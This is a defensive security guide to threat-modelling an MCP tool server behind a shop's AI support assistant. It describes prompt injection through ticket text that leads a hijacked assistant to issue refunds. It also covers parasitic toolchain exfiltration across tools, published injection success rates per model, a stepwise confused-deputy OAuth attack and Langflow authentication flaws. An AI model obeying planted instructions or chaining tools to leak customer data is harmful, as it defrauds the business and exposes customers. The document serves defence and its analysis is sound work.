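Suppose the support server receives a request to refund £18.50 on order A-1042. It could have come from an assistant working normally, a hijacked assistant, an employee typing at a command line to refund a friend, or a thief using that employee's token. The token, the tool and the arguments would be identical in all four cases.

The client's name doesn't prove who is making the call, because the Model Context Protocol does not verify it. The Agentic AI Foundation published a sample request for the protocol's July 2026 revision that uses curl, a command-line program for sending web requests, and gives the client's name as "curl-client". Anyone sending that request could type "ShopAssistant" instead. A missing name is also weak evidence, because the protocol only recommends that clients identify themselves.

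Other clues are better but still weak. A request from an unfamiliar network address may come from someone using a stolen token, or from an employee working in a hotel. Speed is also ambiguous. GTG-1002's agents made several requests a second at their peak, too fast for a human working by hand, but a legitimate AI assistant also works faster than a person.

Even a series of refused calls can be innocent. Errico and colleagues point out that people expect an agent to try something else when it gets an error, and MCP's error messages are meant to help it do that. An agent looking for a way around a limit and an agent correcting a mistyped order number will both be refused and then try again.

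Some servers make the problem worse by not trying to tell callers apart. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* traces this to the lack of a stable caller identifier that a server can rely on. Developers often respond by asking a user to authorise the server once and storing that authorisation for later calls. This lets an agent work without interrupting anyone, but it also creates a standing permission that the next caller inherits. If a manager connected the support server to the shop's bank in this way, a trainee's hijacked assistant could use the manager's authorisation an hour later.

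### Designing for callers the server cannot distinguish

Since the server can't reliably work out who is behind a valid token, the shop should decide what that token can do as if the worst caller in the table held it. The hijacked agent, the agent exceeding its instructions, the dishonest employee, the compromised client and the thief all present a valid employee token. A limit on the number of records that one token can read restrains all five without the server having to tell them apart.

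The server needs different protection against the other callers. Requiring a token stops a web page or local process that has no credential. Another tenant has a valid token, so the server must check on every call that the record or state handle belongs to that tenant's shop.

A limit per token works only if each employee has their own token. Errico and colleagues report that some organisations share one token or key among all their staff, so every action appears in the logs under the same identity. In the shop, the staff usually read 2,400 records a day in total. If a thief read another 400 using a shared token, the total would rise by 17 percent, which could look like a busy day. On one employee's token, the same theft would raise the count from 40 to 440. Revoking a shared token to stop the thief would also cut off everyone else.

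Individual tokens solve the problem of stored permissions only if the server uses them. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* compares several authorisation patterns and finds that only one properly isolates callers. In that pattern, the server ties each authorisation to a particular caller and checks again when a new caller appears. The trainee's assistant then couldn't use the manager's permission.

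The server also has to repeat any important check that the host performs. If the assistant refuses to propose refunds above £100, that rule restricts only the honest assistant and none of the other callers in the table, so the server's code for `issue_refund` has to enforce the same limit on every call.

Some protections still depend on which caller the shop wants to stop. For large refunds, the server could ask the employee to confirm on a separate device such as a phone. This would stop a thief who has only the token, and would probably stop a hijacked agent if the employee reads the message. It would not stop a dishonest employee, who would just confirm the refund. Stopping that person requires a colleague's approval. Since this takes two people's time on every large refund, the shop has to decide how large a refund must be to justify the extra check.

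## Listing and ranking what each tool could be made to do

To turn a list of callers into a list of threats, the shop has to work out what each caller could make its tools do. It can start with each of the five tools on its own, but it also has to consider what a caller could do by combining them.

### STRIDE applied to the five tools

STRIDE is a checklist from Microsoft whose letters stand for six kinds of threat:

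- Spoofing is acting under someone else's identity.
- Tampering is changing data or code without permission.
- Repudiation is doing something and then denying it, when no record proves otherwise.
- Information disclosure is showing data to someone who should not see it.
- Denial of service is making a service unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers that the attacker's role does not include.

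For each tool, the shop asks how a caller could cause each kind of harm. It then records the caller, the precondition (what must be true for the attack to work), the harm and the type of call. Five tools and six kinds of harm give 30 combinations, many of which yield no threat. The table shows seven threats worth keeping.

| Tool and threat | STRIDE | Caller | Precondition | Harm | Type of call |
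|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_orders`: very broad searches, repeated until the server stalls | D | Compromised client | Nothing limits the size or number of searches | 60 staff lose the assistant | Well-formed |
| `search_orders`: search text that changes the database query | T, I | Authorised person bypassing the AI application | The code pastes the text into the query | The caller reads or alters other data | Malformed |
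| `read_customer`: copying every record | S, I | Thief with a stolen token | The scope is the only limit | The thief has 200,000 customers' details | Well-formed |
| `issue_refund`: a refund that a ticket's planted text asked for | E | Hijacked agent | The model obeys the ticket and nobody stops the call | A customer keeps both the goods and the money | Well-formed |
| `issue_refund`: an employee refunds a friend and blames the assistant | R | Authorised person bypassing the AI application | The log cannot show who decided on the refund | The shop loses money and cannot prove who took it | Well-formed |
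| `export_report`: a file name that leads outside the reports folder | T | Agent exceeding its instructions | The code does not check the name | The report overwrites one of the server's own files | Malformed |
| `fetch_attachment`: the address of an internal administration page | S, I | Hijacked agent | The page trusts any machine on the network | The caller reads internal data | Malformed if the shop has decided which addresses are allowed |

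Some threats fit two letters. For example, a thief who uses an employee's token impersonates the employee and exposes customers' data. *MCP-38* puts credential theft under the same two letters. The letters are mainly there to prompt ideas, so it isn't worth arguing over which one is right.

The precondition column needs the most care, because removing a precondition stops the attack that depends on it. For example, if the internal administration page required a password, the last attack would fail even with `fetch_attachment` unchanged.

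Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) object in *MCPThreatHive* that STRIDE describes predictable software and does not naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning. This matters more when defending a host than a server, because STRIDE can still classify the effects of the refund request that reaches the server. The more serious problem for a server's owner is that an analyst who examines tools one at a time will miss attacks that need two of them.

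### Tools in combination

By design, `read_customer` returns private data and `fetch_attachment` requests web addresses. A web address can contain extra text, so a hijacked assistant could copy a customer's phone number from the record into an address on an attacker's server, and the attacker would then find the number in that server's logs. Each call would look acceptable on its own, because the support server would have handled one lookup of a real customer and one download from a valid URL.

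*Mind Your Server* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a parasitic toolchain attack, in which an agent takes in planted text through a tool that reads outside content, collects private data with a second tool, and sends the data away with a third. In the paper's threat model, the attacker cannot break into the host, the model or any tool server, so checking each server for malicious code would find nothing.

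To see how common suitable tools are, the researchers collected 12,700 MCP servers from public listings. Of these, 2,191 could run without special setup, and 1,360 of those connected successfully, offering 12,230 tools. Three language models read each tool's description, and a tool counted as risky only if all three agreed that it could perform a step of the attack. This flagged 5,666 tools, or 46 percent. In a later version of the paper, the researchers also ran the tools. The share fell to 8.7 percent, and the number of servers that could perform the whole attack alone fell from 93 to two.

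That drop is a good reason not to build a threat list from tool descriptions alone. However, the lower figure may be an underestimate, because about 30 percent of the servers needed hard-to-get accounts on outside services.

Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains of three tools and tried each ten times in Cursor, an AI code editor, with human approval switched off. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. Success depended partly on whether the tools belonged together. A chain that fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email worked eight times out of ten, while one that ended by naming a music collection never worked.

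The choice of model mattered even more. In a further test with five clients and three styles of planted prompt, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 gave in to 45 of 60 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53 of 75. The results for the first two models are encouraging, but an attacker who can keep rewriting a ticket can try more than three prompts. Approval prompts also offer limited protection because many users turn them off. The paper cites published usage figures showing that about 20 percent of new users approve everything automatically, and over 40 percent of experienced users do.

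The shop can check for such chains by marking each tool with the steps it could perform:

- `search_orders` and `read_customer` return private data.
- `fetch_attachment` brings in outside text and can also send data out.
- `export_report` can send data out if people outside the support team can open the folder.
- `issue_refund` does none of these, but `search_orders` can supply the order numbers it needs.

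So the support server alone could provide every step of a chain. Removing `fetch_attachment` would not be enough to prevent an attack, because the assistant may also connect to the shop's email. Nine of the ten chains in the experiment crossed from one server to another, and in a chain like that the support server would handle only the lookup. Its owner should therefore assume that anything `read_customer` returns to a hijacked agent can leave the company.

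### Scoring threats with DREAD

The shop can't fix every threat at once, so it needs to rank them. DREAD, also from Microsoft, rates each threat on five scales and adds the ratings. The scales are damage, reproducibility (how easily an attacker can repeat the attack), exploitability (how little skill or equipment it takes), affected users and discoverability (how easily an attacker can find the weakness).

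*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (March 2026) applies both methods to MCP. It lists 57 threats across five components: 10 in the host and client, 13 in the model, 19 in the tool server, 10 in the data stores and 5 in the authorization server. The journal version, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), counts the host and client as separate components, for a total of six.

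Each threat gets a score out of 50, and scores of 40 or more are critical. Denial of service against a tool server is critical, while token replay, where someone reuses a token the server should have rejected, falls just short:

| Rating | Denial of service | Token replay |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 10 (system unavailable) | 8 (individuals' non-sensitive data compromised) |
| Reproducibility | 7.5 (easy) | 7.5 (easy) |
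| Exploitability | 5 (attack tools are available) | 5 (attack tools are available) |
| Affected users | 10 (all) | 10 (all) |
| Discoverability | 10 (easily discoverable) | 8 (publicly known) |
| Total | 42.5 | 38.5 |

This order would be wrong for the support server. An outage would delay tickets until someone restarted the server, but a thief with a valid token could copy 200,000 customer records, and the shop could never get the copies back. Both threats score 10 for affected users, although the outage directly affects 60 employees and the theft affects every customer.

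Raising token replay's damage rating to the maximum would not fix this. Its total would rise to 40.5, still below the outage's 42.5, because the outage gets two more points for being easier to discover. The shop would also have to lower the outage's damage rating, for example to 5, which would reduce the outage's total to 37.5. The original order would suit a server that dispatches ambulances, where an outage could lead to deaths.

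The damage scale has other problems for a shop. It gives information disclosure a 5 and has no level for stolen money. Overbroad permissions score only 21 and misuse of a tool's functions 22.5, both in the medium band, although these threats come closest to well-formed abuse. Overbroad permissions score low partly because the study rates exploiting them as requiring advanced programming and networking skills. But a support employee who already has too much access only has to ask the assistant for a record. Changing that rating from 2.5 to 10 would raise the score to 28.5 and move the threat into the high band.

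The study concludes that client-side weaknesses are the most severe, but its scores support this less than it might seem. None of the 10 threats listed under the host and client is critical, while six of the 19 server threats are. The conclusion rests mainly on tool poisoning, the planting of instructions in a tool's description, which scores 46.5. The study lists it under data stores but argues that the harm happens in the client. This focus is reasonable for a study of malicious servers, but the server rows matter more to someone defending a server against its callers. The server scores are judgements, since the study did not test server vulnerabilities. The arithmetic also has at least one error, as the ratings for SQL injection, an attack through database queries, add up to 32.5 but the printed total is 30.

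Shen and colleagues offer a more elaborate formula. It gives 35 percent of the weight to impact, 30 percent to the attack's success rate, 20 percent to how long the effects last and 15 percent to ease. It then multiplies the result by 1.15 if the attack chains several tools and by 1.20 if it works on the model's reasoning, up to a maximum score of 10. Scoring chained attacks higher is an improvement on DREAD, but few organizations know an attack's success rate. In the experiments on parasitic toolchains, that rate ranged from zero to 75 percent depending on the model, enough on its own to change the score by more than two points.

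### A simpler ranking for the support server

The shop doesn't need a formula if it answers three questions about each threat. How much harm could one caller do, measured in units the shop already uses, such as records, pounds or delayed tickets? Can the shop undo that harm? How many defences must fail before it happens?

The ranking runs from large harm that the shop cannot undo down to harm it can quickly repair. Among threats with similar harm, the one that needs fewer defences to fail ranks higher. The table ranks three threats to the shop, which currently has no limit on calls.

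| Rank | Threat | Harm | Can the shop undo it? | Defences that must fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thief copies customer records with a stolen token | Up to 200,000 records | No | One: the protection of the token |
| 2 | A hijacked assistant reads records and sends them out through `fetch_attachment` | About 300 records in ten minutes | No | Two: the model's judgement and the approval prompt |
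| 3 | A compromised client floods the server with searches | 300 delayed tickets an hour | Yes, by blocking the client, restarting the server and working overtime | One: the security of an employee's computer |

The figure of 300 records is based on the assistant making one call a second and needing two calls per record, and on someone noticing after ten minutes. The figure of 300 tickets is based on 60 employees each handling five an hour. These are rough guesses, but they are easier for a colleague to challenge than a discoverability rating of 8.

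If the planted text were in a help page that all 60 assistants read, the hijacked assistants could compromise 18,000 records in the same ten minutes, and they would become nearly as urgent as the stolen token. The flood still ranks last, even though only one defence guards against it, because the number of defences affects the order only of threats that would do similar harm.

Counting defences is the weakest part of this method, because it treats them all as equally strong and independent. An employee who approves everything automatically removes one of the two defences against the hijacked assistant. The other depends on which model the assistant runs. A sensible tie-breaker is to rank a threat higher if only a model's judgement stops it, since an attacker can usually try again easily.

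The shop should also re-sort the list whenever it adds a defence. A daily limit on lookups, for instance, would reduce the harm from a stolen token and might move another threat to the top.

### Checking the list against the OWASP MCP Top 10

A published list can show the shop what it has missed. OWASP's *MCP Top 10* comes from a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, and is still a beta version. Its ten categories are:

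1. Exposed tokens and other secrets
2. Permissions that grow over time
3. Tool poisoning
4. Attacks on the software supply chain
5. Command injection
6. Prompt injection through material the model reads
7. Weak authentication and authorization
8. Missing logs
9. "Shadow" servers that nobody approved
10. Context shared too widely between tasks or users

Four of the shop's seven threats clearly fit a category. The stolen token belongs under exposed secrets, the altered database query under command injection, the refund from planted text under prompt injection, and the employee who blames the assistant under missing logs. The misplaced report file and the internal web page fit less well, though a broad reading of command injection could cover both. No category covers the flood of searches.

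OWASP's list leaves out denial of service, but the March study rates it critical, so the shop should keep it on its own list, even in last place. The two also disagree about logs. OWASP gives missing logs their own category, while the study scores insufficient auditability, its only repudiation threat, at just 15 out of 50. OWASP's view of logs is the better one for a server that pays out refunds.

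There is no category for combinations of tools either. *MCP-38* criticizes two other OWASP lists, one for language model applications and one for AI agents, for the same omission. Its own catalogue includes tool chains but keeps only threats that someone has already carried out in a laboratory or against a real system. That rule is sensible for a general catalogue but too strict for a single organization, which should also record attacks that would work on its own tools even if nobody has published an example.

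The OWASP list is most useful for finding risks that a review of the five known tools would miss. Under shadow servers, for example, the shop should check whether a developer once set up a test copy of the support server with real customer data and a default password. The official server's defences would not stop a caller who found that copy.

### Signs of a poor threat list

The easiest fault to spot is a threat with no named caller. The March study has an entry called "Unpredictable Behavior", in which an unstable model sends irregular or disruptive requests, and gives it 33 points. The entry doesn't specify whether someone caused the instability or which requests do the damage, so a developer could not choose a defence from it. "Prompt injection" on its own has the same fault. The shop's version should state that text in a customer's ticket leads the assistant to use the employee's token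 to refund an order the customer has kept.

A list that contains only malformed calls usually means that someone only ran a code scanner. Scanners can find an unchecked file name, but they can't determine how many records an employee needs. A list that covers each tool only separately is also incomplete, because it leaves out attacks that combine tools.

The defences can also show that a list of threats is poor. If most of them are approval prompts or instructions to the model, the author has probably considered only an honest host. A list in which every threat already has a working defence is also suspect, because the author may have started from the defences and written down the threats they stop.

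## Checking who is calling and on whose authority

Every caller in the shop's table of seven threats holds an employee's token, so a login check alone would stop none of them. The server still needs the check, because otherwise anyone who could reach it could carry out the same attacks without a token. MCP is stateless, so the server has to repeat the check on every request.

### The order of the checks

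Many authorization servers issue access tokens as signed blocks of JSON. Decoded, one employee's token might contain these claims (the values are invented):

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "staff-17",
  "aud": "https://tools.shop.example/support",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:write",
  "exp": 1791374400
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, meaning the authorization server that created the token, `sub` is the user and `aud` is the audience. The expiry time, `exp`, counts seconds since 1970 and works out as noon on 7 October 2026, Universal Time. When a request to refund order A-1042 arrives with this token, the support server can check it in this order:

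| Check | What the server compares | Reply if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Token present | The `Authorization` header of this request | 401, with directions for signing in |
| Signature and issuer | The signature, using the key of the authorization server it trusts | 401 |
| Expiry | `exp` and the current time | 401 |
| Audience | `aud` and the server's own address | 401 |
| User and client | `sub` and `client_id`, against current staff and approved clients | 403 |
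| Tool | `scope` and the scope that `issue_refund` needs | 403, with the missing scope |
| Object | Order A-1042 and the orders this employee may refund | 403 |

The server has to check the signature before using any of the claims, because anyone can write JSON that names `staff-17` as the user.

The audience check depends on three parties. The client puts the server's address in a `resource` parameter when it requests the token, the authorization server writes that address into the token, and the tool server compares it with its own. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should give the most specific address they can. If the shop ran its support and warehouse servers under one domain, a token for `https://tools.shop.example` might work at both, while a token for the longer address in the example should work only at the support server.

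Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this protection works only if the authorization server supports it. Clients must send the parameter either way, but an authorization server that ignores it may issue tokens with no usable audience. The tool server must then reject every token unless it can verify another way that it is the intended recipient. If this locks out all 60 employees, a developer may be tempted to switch the check off.

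WorkOS (2026) describes both the `resource` parameter and the server's audience check as "still widely omitted". WorkOS sells sign-in software, so it has an interest in saying this. The owner of a server can test it by sending a valid token for another service and seeing whether the server rejects it.

An attacker can steal access tokens from a client's storage or a server's logs, so the specification recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage. A thief who calls `read_customer` once a second can copy 3,600 of the shop's 200,000 records, or under 2 percent, before a one-hour token expires, but could copy all of them with a three-day token.

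Clients often also hold a refresh token, which gets them new access tokens without another sign-in. Someone who steals it can keep getting access after the hour is up. For public clients, which can't keep a secret (desktop applications, for example), MCP requires authorization servers to replace the refresh token each time it is used. If the thief uses the stolen copy first, the employee's copy stops working, and an unexpected sign-in prompt may reveal the theft.

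A signed token normally remains valid until it expires, even if the employee has left the company. The server should therefore also look up `staff-17` in a current staff list, or check with the authorization server that the token is still active.

### Permission for the tool and for the object

A server that verifies who is calling can still give away other people's data if it doesn't check what the caller is allowed to access. This happened in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents and workflows. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026), before version 1.9.2 any logged-in user could run another user's workflow by putting its ID in a request. Langflow didn't check whether the user had a right to that workflow.

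The security company Sysdig saw an attacker exploit this flaw on 25 June 2026. The attacker sent the hijacked workflows a prompt asking for passwords and keys to other services, which workflows often contain. On a server with one owner, the flaw gave the attacker nothing new, because they were already using a worse flaw to run code. It mattered more where several customers shared a service. Sandboxes around each customer's workflows could contain the attacker's code, but Langflow itself would run the victim's workflow with the victim's credentials.

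A token with `refunds:write` shows the support server only that the employee may issue refunds in general. The server's own code must check whether this employee may refund this order. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes alone as a common mistake.

Another mistake is to assume that hiding a tool restricts access to it. Suppose the shop wants trainees to search for orders but not issue refunds, so a developer leaves `issue_refund` out of the list that trainees' assistants receive. An assistant working normally will then rarely try the tool, because its model hasn't been given the name. But a caller can send the tool's name without requesting the list. A trainee can learn the name from a colleague, and planted text that tells a hijacked agent to issue a refund can include it.

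The current revision of the Model Context Protocol also stops tool lists from varying between connections, so a server can no longer reveal extra tools partway through a session as a substitute for checking permission.

Langflow had a similar problem with old web addresses that its developers had deprecated but left working. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* reports that only the new addresses checked who owned a workflow. Any logged-in user who knew an old address could run parts of another customer's private workflows. The shop should put the refusal in the code that runs `issue_refund`, so that it applies however the caller found the tool.

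### How far the server can identify the client

The `client_id` in a token is better evidence than the name a client gives in each request, because the authorization server has checked it. How much better it is depends on how the client registered.

MCP now prefers to identify clients with a Client ID Metadata Document. The client's ID is a web address, and the authorization server downloads a document from it that lists the client's name and redirect addresses. After the user approves access, the browser delivers an authorization code to one of these redirect addresses, and the client exchanges the code for a token. Only someone who controls `assistant.example` can publish a document there, so the ID is tied to the assistant's maker.

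This works less well for programs on an employee's own computer. Such programs commonly receive the code at `localhost`, an address that means "this machine". The document can't prove which program on the machine is listening. Model Context Protocol describes the resulting impersonation:

1. A malicious program on the employee's computer starts a sign-in and gives the real assistant's web address as its client ID.
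2. The authorization server downloads the real assistant's document and shows the employee the real assistant's name.
3. The employee approves, and the browser delivers the code to the malicious program, which is listening on `localhost`.

PKCE, a standard protection for authorization codes, doesn't prevent this. With PKCE, the client generates a secret, sends a scrambled version of it at the start of the sign-in, and must produce the original to exchange the code. This stops a program that intercepts someone else's code from using it. Here the malicious program started the sign-in itself, so it has the secret. A list of trusted domains doesn't help either, because the impersonator uses a trusted one.

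Model Context Protocol requires authorization servers to show the redirect address clearly during sign-in, and recommends an extra warning when a client uses only `localhost` redirect addresses. An employee who sees this warning every week when signing in to the real assistant will probably ignore it when a fake one triggers it. Authorization servers may also demand further evidence of which program is requesting access, but the specification doesn't require it.

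The current revision also requires clients that still use dynamic registration to declare what type of application they are. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that this lets authorization servers apply suitable checks to web applications and to programs installed on a device. However, the client supplies this information itself.

The shop can reasonably use `client_id` to reject software it hasn't approved and to make its logs more informative. It should not allow larger refunds just because a token names the official assistant.

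### The confused-deputy attack on an MCP proxy

Suppose the shop adds another tool server that lets assistants book parcel collections with an outside courier. This server is an MCP proxy, meaning it passes requests to another company's service. The courier's authorization server treats the proxy as a single client with a fixed ID, `shop-proxy`, whichever assistant is using it. The proxy lets MCP clients register themselves and issues them its own codes and tokens.

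An attacker can exploit this arrangement as follows:

1. An employee connects the official assistant and approves access on the courier's consent screen. The courier stores a cookie in the employee's browser to remember that the employee has approved `shop-proxy`.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own website as its redirect address.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a sign-in for the new client.
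4. The employee clicks. The courier receives a request from `shop-proxy`, finds the cookie and skips its consent screen.
5. The courier sends an authorization code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a courier token.
6. The proxy creates its own authorization code for the new client and sends the browser to the attacker's website with it.
7. The attacker exchanges that code for one of the proxy's tokens and books collections as the employee.

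The employee sees no consent screen after the click. The proxy is the confused deputy, because it acts for a client the employee has never heard of, using the authority the employee gave to the official assistant. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker prepared the sign-in and can choose the secret.

The checks on each request don't catch the stolen access either. The proxy issued the token for its own address and for a real employee, so the signature, expiry and audience are all correct. The proxy therefore has to stop the attack before it issues the token.

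Per-client consent blocks the attack between steps 3 and 4. The proxy keeps a record of which clients each employee has approved and checks it before sending the browser to the courier. The attacker's client isn't in the record, so the proxy shows its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it requests at the courier and its redirect address. If the employee declines, the browser never sends the cookie to the courier and the attacker gets no code.

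An attacker could try to bypass the consent page with a link straight to the courier's sign-in page. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires the proxy to create a random value, `state`, for each sign-in and to reject any code that comes back from the courier without it. The proxy must store a copy of `state` in the browser only after the employee approves, because otherwise a link that skipped the consent page could still succeed. The proxy must also prevent other websites from embedding its consent page, since an attacker could disguise the approval button as something harmless.

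A consent page stops the attack from happening silently, but an employee can still approve the malicious client by mistake. A self-registered client can use the name "ShopAssistant", so the redirect address on the page is more useful than the name. Deprecating dynamic registration probably won't end the attack either, because an attacker can publish a metadata document on their own domain, and a proxy that accepts any web address as a client ID would accept it. Since all 60 employees use the same assistant, the shop can restrict client IDs to that assistant's domain.

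### Why a server must not forward a client's token

A developer could avoid much of this work by letting the client get a courier token directly and having the proxy pass it along. This is called token passthrough in the Model Context Protocol, which forbids it.

One problem is that the proxy would accept tokens issued for another service. Any program that legitimately held an employee's courier token, such as a label-printing application, could use it to call the proxy's tools. Anyone who stole the token from that application could do the same.

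Forwarding also weakens controls at both ends. The proxy may be unable to read a token that the courier issued, and then it can't identify the calling client or apply per-client limits. The courier's logs may attribute the requests to the client instead of the proxy that sent them, which complicates an investigation. The token goes unchecked if the proxy and the courier each rely on the other to check it.

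The proxy must instead use a separate token for the courier, issued by the courier's authorization server. It can hold one token per employee, as in the attack above, or use a single credential for everyone, as the support server does with the payment system. Using one token per employee takes more work to manage, but the courier can limit or block one employee without affecting the rest.

### State handles and whom they belong to

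Without sessions, the support server needs a state handle to build a large report in stages. The first call to `export_report` returns the handle `report-1042`, and the assistant includes it in later calls to add pages or download the report.

State handle hijacking occurs when someone else sends that handle and the server accepts it. If the server numbers its reports in sequence, an employee who receives `report-1042` can guess that `report-1041` belongs to a colleague. Model Context Protocol recommends long random handles instead, and adds that expiry dates can reduce the risk further.

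Random handles protect against guessing but not against leaks. A state handle passes through the model's conversation, unlike the old session identifier, which the model didn't need to see. So the handle may end up in a saved transcript, or a hijacked agent could copy it into an email.

The better remedy is to bind each handle to a user. The server stores the report under a key that combines the user ID and the handle, such as `staff-17:report-1042`, and takes the user ID from the verified token on every request. If `staff-23` sends the same handle, the server looks for `staff-23:report-1042` and finds nothing. Another employee therefore can't open the report with a leaked handle.

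The user's ID must come from the token because a caller can write anything in an argument. Langflow instead stored some chat histories under an identifier that anonymous visitors supplied, and one of its public pages revealed workflow owners' IDs. IBM reports that a visitor who supplied an owner's ID could read that owner's chat history and insert messages into it.

Binding handles to verified users doesn't separate two programs that act for the same employee, so a hijacked assistant can open any report that belongs to its user. A server without authentication has no verified users to bind handles to.

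### Local servers, other programs and web pages

Other programs on a developer's laptop can call a tool server running there, and in some cases so can a web page in the browser. The server therefore needs authentication even if outsiders can't reach the laptop.

The simplest protection is to avoid opening a network port. A local server that runs as a subprocess has no address for other programs to call. If the server has to use HTTP, the Model Context Protocol recommends requiring a token or using a Unix domain socket, a local connection that the operating system can restrict to certain users. The socket keeps out other people's accounts on a shared machine, but malware running under the developer's account may still be able to connect to it. The token has a similar weakness if the malware can read the file that stores it.

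A server can safely check that a request comes from `localhost` only if it gets that information from the operating system. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* describes a Langflow function that was meant to accept only local requests but relied on information the caller could influence. A remote user with an account could bypass the restriction and write MCP server settings into the configuration files of programming tools on the host machine. Those settings can include startup commands, so a user who can write them may be able to run code.

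Web pages are a danger when a server allows every website to read its replies. Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another's replies, but a server can grant exceptions, and Langflow's default settings granted them to all sites. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* warns that this setting, together with a flaw in Langflow's login, could let any website steal a token from a visitor whose browser could reach the Langflow server. The token gave full administrative access and lasted 365 days.

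### Langflow's repeated authentication failures

That login flaw was one of several in 2026 that gave anonymous callers superuser rights in Langflow. The cause was auto-login, a feature that was on by default and issued a superuser token to anyone who could reach the login address.

IBM, which maintains Langflow, published a further bulletin on 28 October 2026. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports IBM's finding that the earlier fixes shortened the token's lifetime but did not stop the server from issuing tokens to anonymous callers. IBM lists this flaw as CVE-2026-93680. A companion flaw, CVE-2026-110186, let anonymous callers run their own code on the server.

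Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, reports that IBM rates both flaws 9.8 out of 10 for severity. They affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and IBM offers no workaround other than upgrading to 1.13.0. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) also names that version as the fix. The IBM bulletin covers two less severe flaws that require an account. One of them, rated 8.8, lets a user get Langflow's built-in AI assistant to write and submit code containing operating system commands.

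Langflow's MCP features had related problems. IBM's *Unauthenticated Cross-User MCP Resource Access and Tool Execution* describes anonymous callers who could list other users' private tools and run tools with superuser rights, even in projects whose owners had set up OAuth. The August bulletin covers a flaw in Langflow's list of authentication settings that required a key. The list left out the default, "none", so in some configurations the server treated callers with no credentials as the superuser. IBM attributes this flaw, too, to an incomplete earlier fix.

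These cases expose two weaknesses that the checks in the table would miss. First, a token from the auto-login address was genuine because Langflow had issued it, so inspecting it more carefully would not have revealed an intruder. Developers have to protect the place that issues tokens as well as the place that accepts them. Second, when Langflow's code could not identify a caller, it defaulted to the most powerful account, although the safe response is to refuse the call.

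One product's history isn't enough to show how common such mistakes are elsewhere, but it suggests an easy test for the shop. The shop can call each tool without a token under every authentication setting, including the default. The incomplete fixes are the reason to repeat the test after each upgrade.

### What a valid token cannot show

Suppose the shop has made none of these mistakes, but text planted in a ticket leads the assistant to request a refund for an order that arrived intact.

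The request carries `staff-17`'s token, which has a valid signature, the right audience and 40 minutes until it expires. The employee is on today's staff list, the client is the approved assistant, and the token includes `refunds:write`. Even a strict object check would pass, because the order belongs to the customer whose ticket the employee has open. The server issues the refund and logs it as made by `staff-17` through the official assistant.

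The log correctly records whose authority the assistant used, but it can't show who intended the refund. Requiring a fresh sign-in before every refund would give the employee a chance to notice the refund, but an employee who was expecting to sign in would produce another valid token for the same request.

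## Limiting each caller to the least privilege it needs

A harmful request can come with a genuine token, so the shop needs to limit the damage that a genuine token can do. The principle of least privilege is to give each caller only the access its current task requires. The NSA finds that even MCP implementations with authentication often don't separate permission to read data from permission to create, change or delete it.

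### Scopes for the five tools

A single scope that covers every tool, such as `support:all`, would be the quickest design, but anyone who stole a token with that scope could use all five tools. The shop couldn't withdraw the scope without stopping the employee's other work, and its logs wouldn't show what kind of access each task had needed. Model Context Protocol lists catch-all scopes as a common mistake.

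Separating reading from writing is a good start, but a caller can do serious harm with `read_customer` and `fetch_attachment` without changing anything. The shop should therefore give each tool its own scope and grant the riskier ones later:

| Scope | Tool | When the assistant gets it |
|---|---|---|
| `orders:read` | `search_orders` | At sign-in |
| `customers:read` | `read_customer` | When a ticket first requires a customer's details |
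| `refunds:write` | `issue_refund` | At the first refund |
| `attachments:fetch` | `fetch_attachment` | When a ticket first has an attachment |
| `reports:export` | `export_report` | Only if the user is a manager |

Every signed-in assistant can call `search_orders`, so its results should leave out names and addresses. The authorization server should refuse `reports:export` to support staff even if their client requests it.

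### How a client gets a further scope

The assistant's first request carries no token, so the server refuses it and names the one scope needed to begin:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://tools.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/support",
  scope="orders:read"
```

The `resource_metadata` address leads to a document that identifies the authorization server. The employee signs in there, and the client receives a token with `orders:read`. Later the employee asks for a refund on the broken mug. The client calls `issue_refund` with the same token, and the server replies with a scope challenge:

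```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="refunds:write",
  resource_metadata="https://tools.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/support",
  error_description="Issuing a refund requires refunds:write"
```

The client adds the new scope to the ones it already had and sends the employee's browser back to the authorization server. Decoded, the main parts of that request are:

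```text
client_id = https://assistant.example/client.json
resource  = https://tools.shop.example/support
scope     = orders:read refunds:write
```

If the authorization server issues a new token, the client repeats the refund request. Under the Model Context Protocol, the client should retry only a few times before treating the refusal as final.

The client has to request `orders:read` again because the new token replaces the old one. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a client that requested only the scope in the latest challenge. Each new permission replaced an earlier one, the next call failed without it, and the client looped endlessly. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision clarifies that clients should keep their earlier scopes.

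This fix weakens security because a token's permissions only grow. An assistant that has handled one refund and one attachment by mid-morning still holds both scopes in the afternoon. The shop can counter this at the authorization server, which may grant fewer scopes than the client requests. The server could leave out `refunds:write` whenever the client renews its token, but the client would then face another challenge before the next refund.

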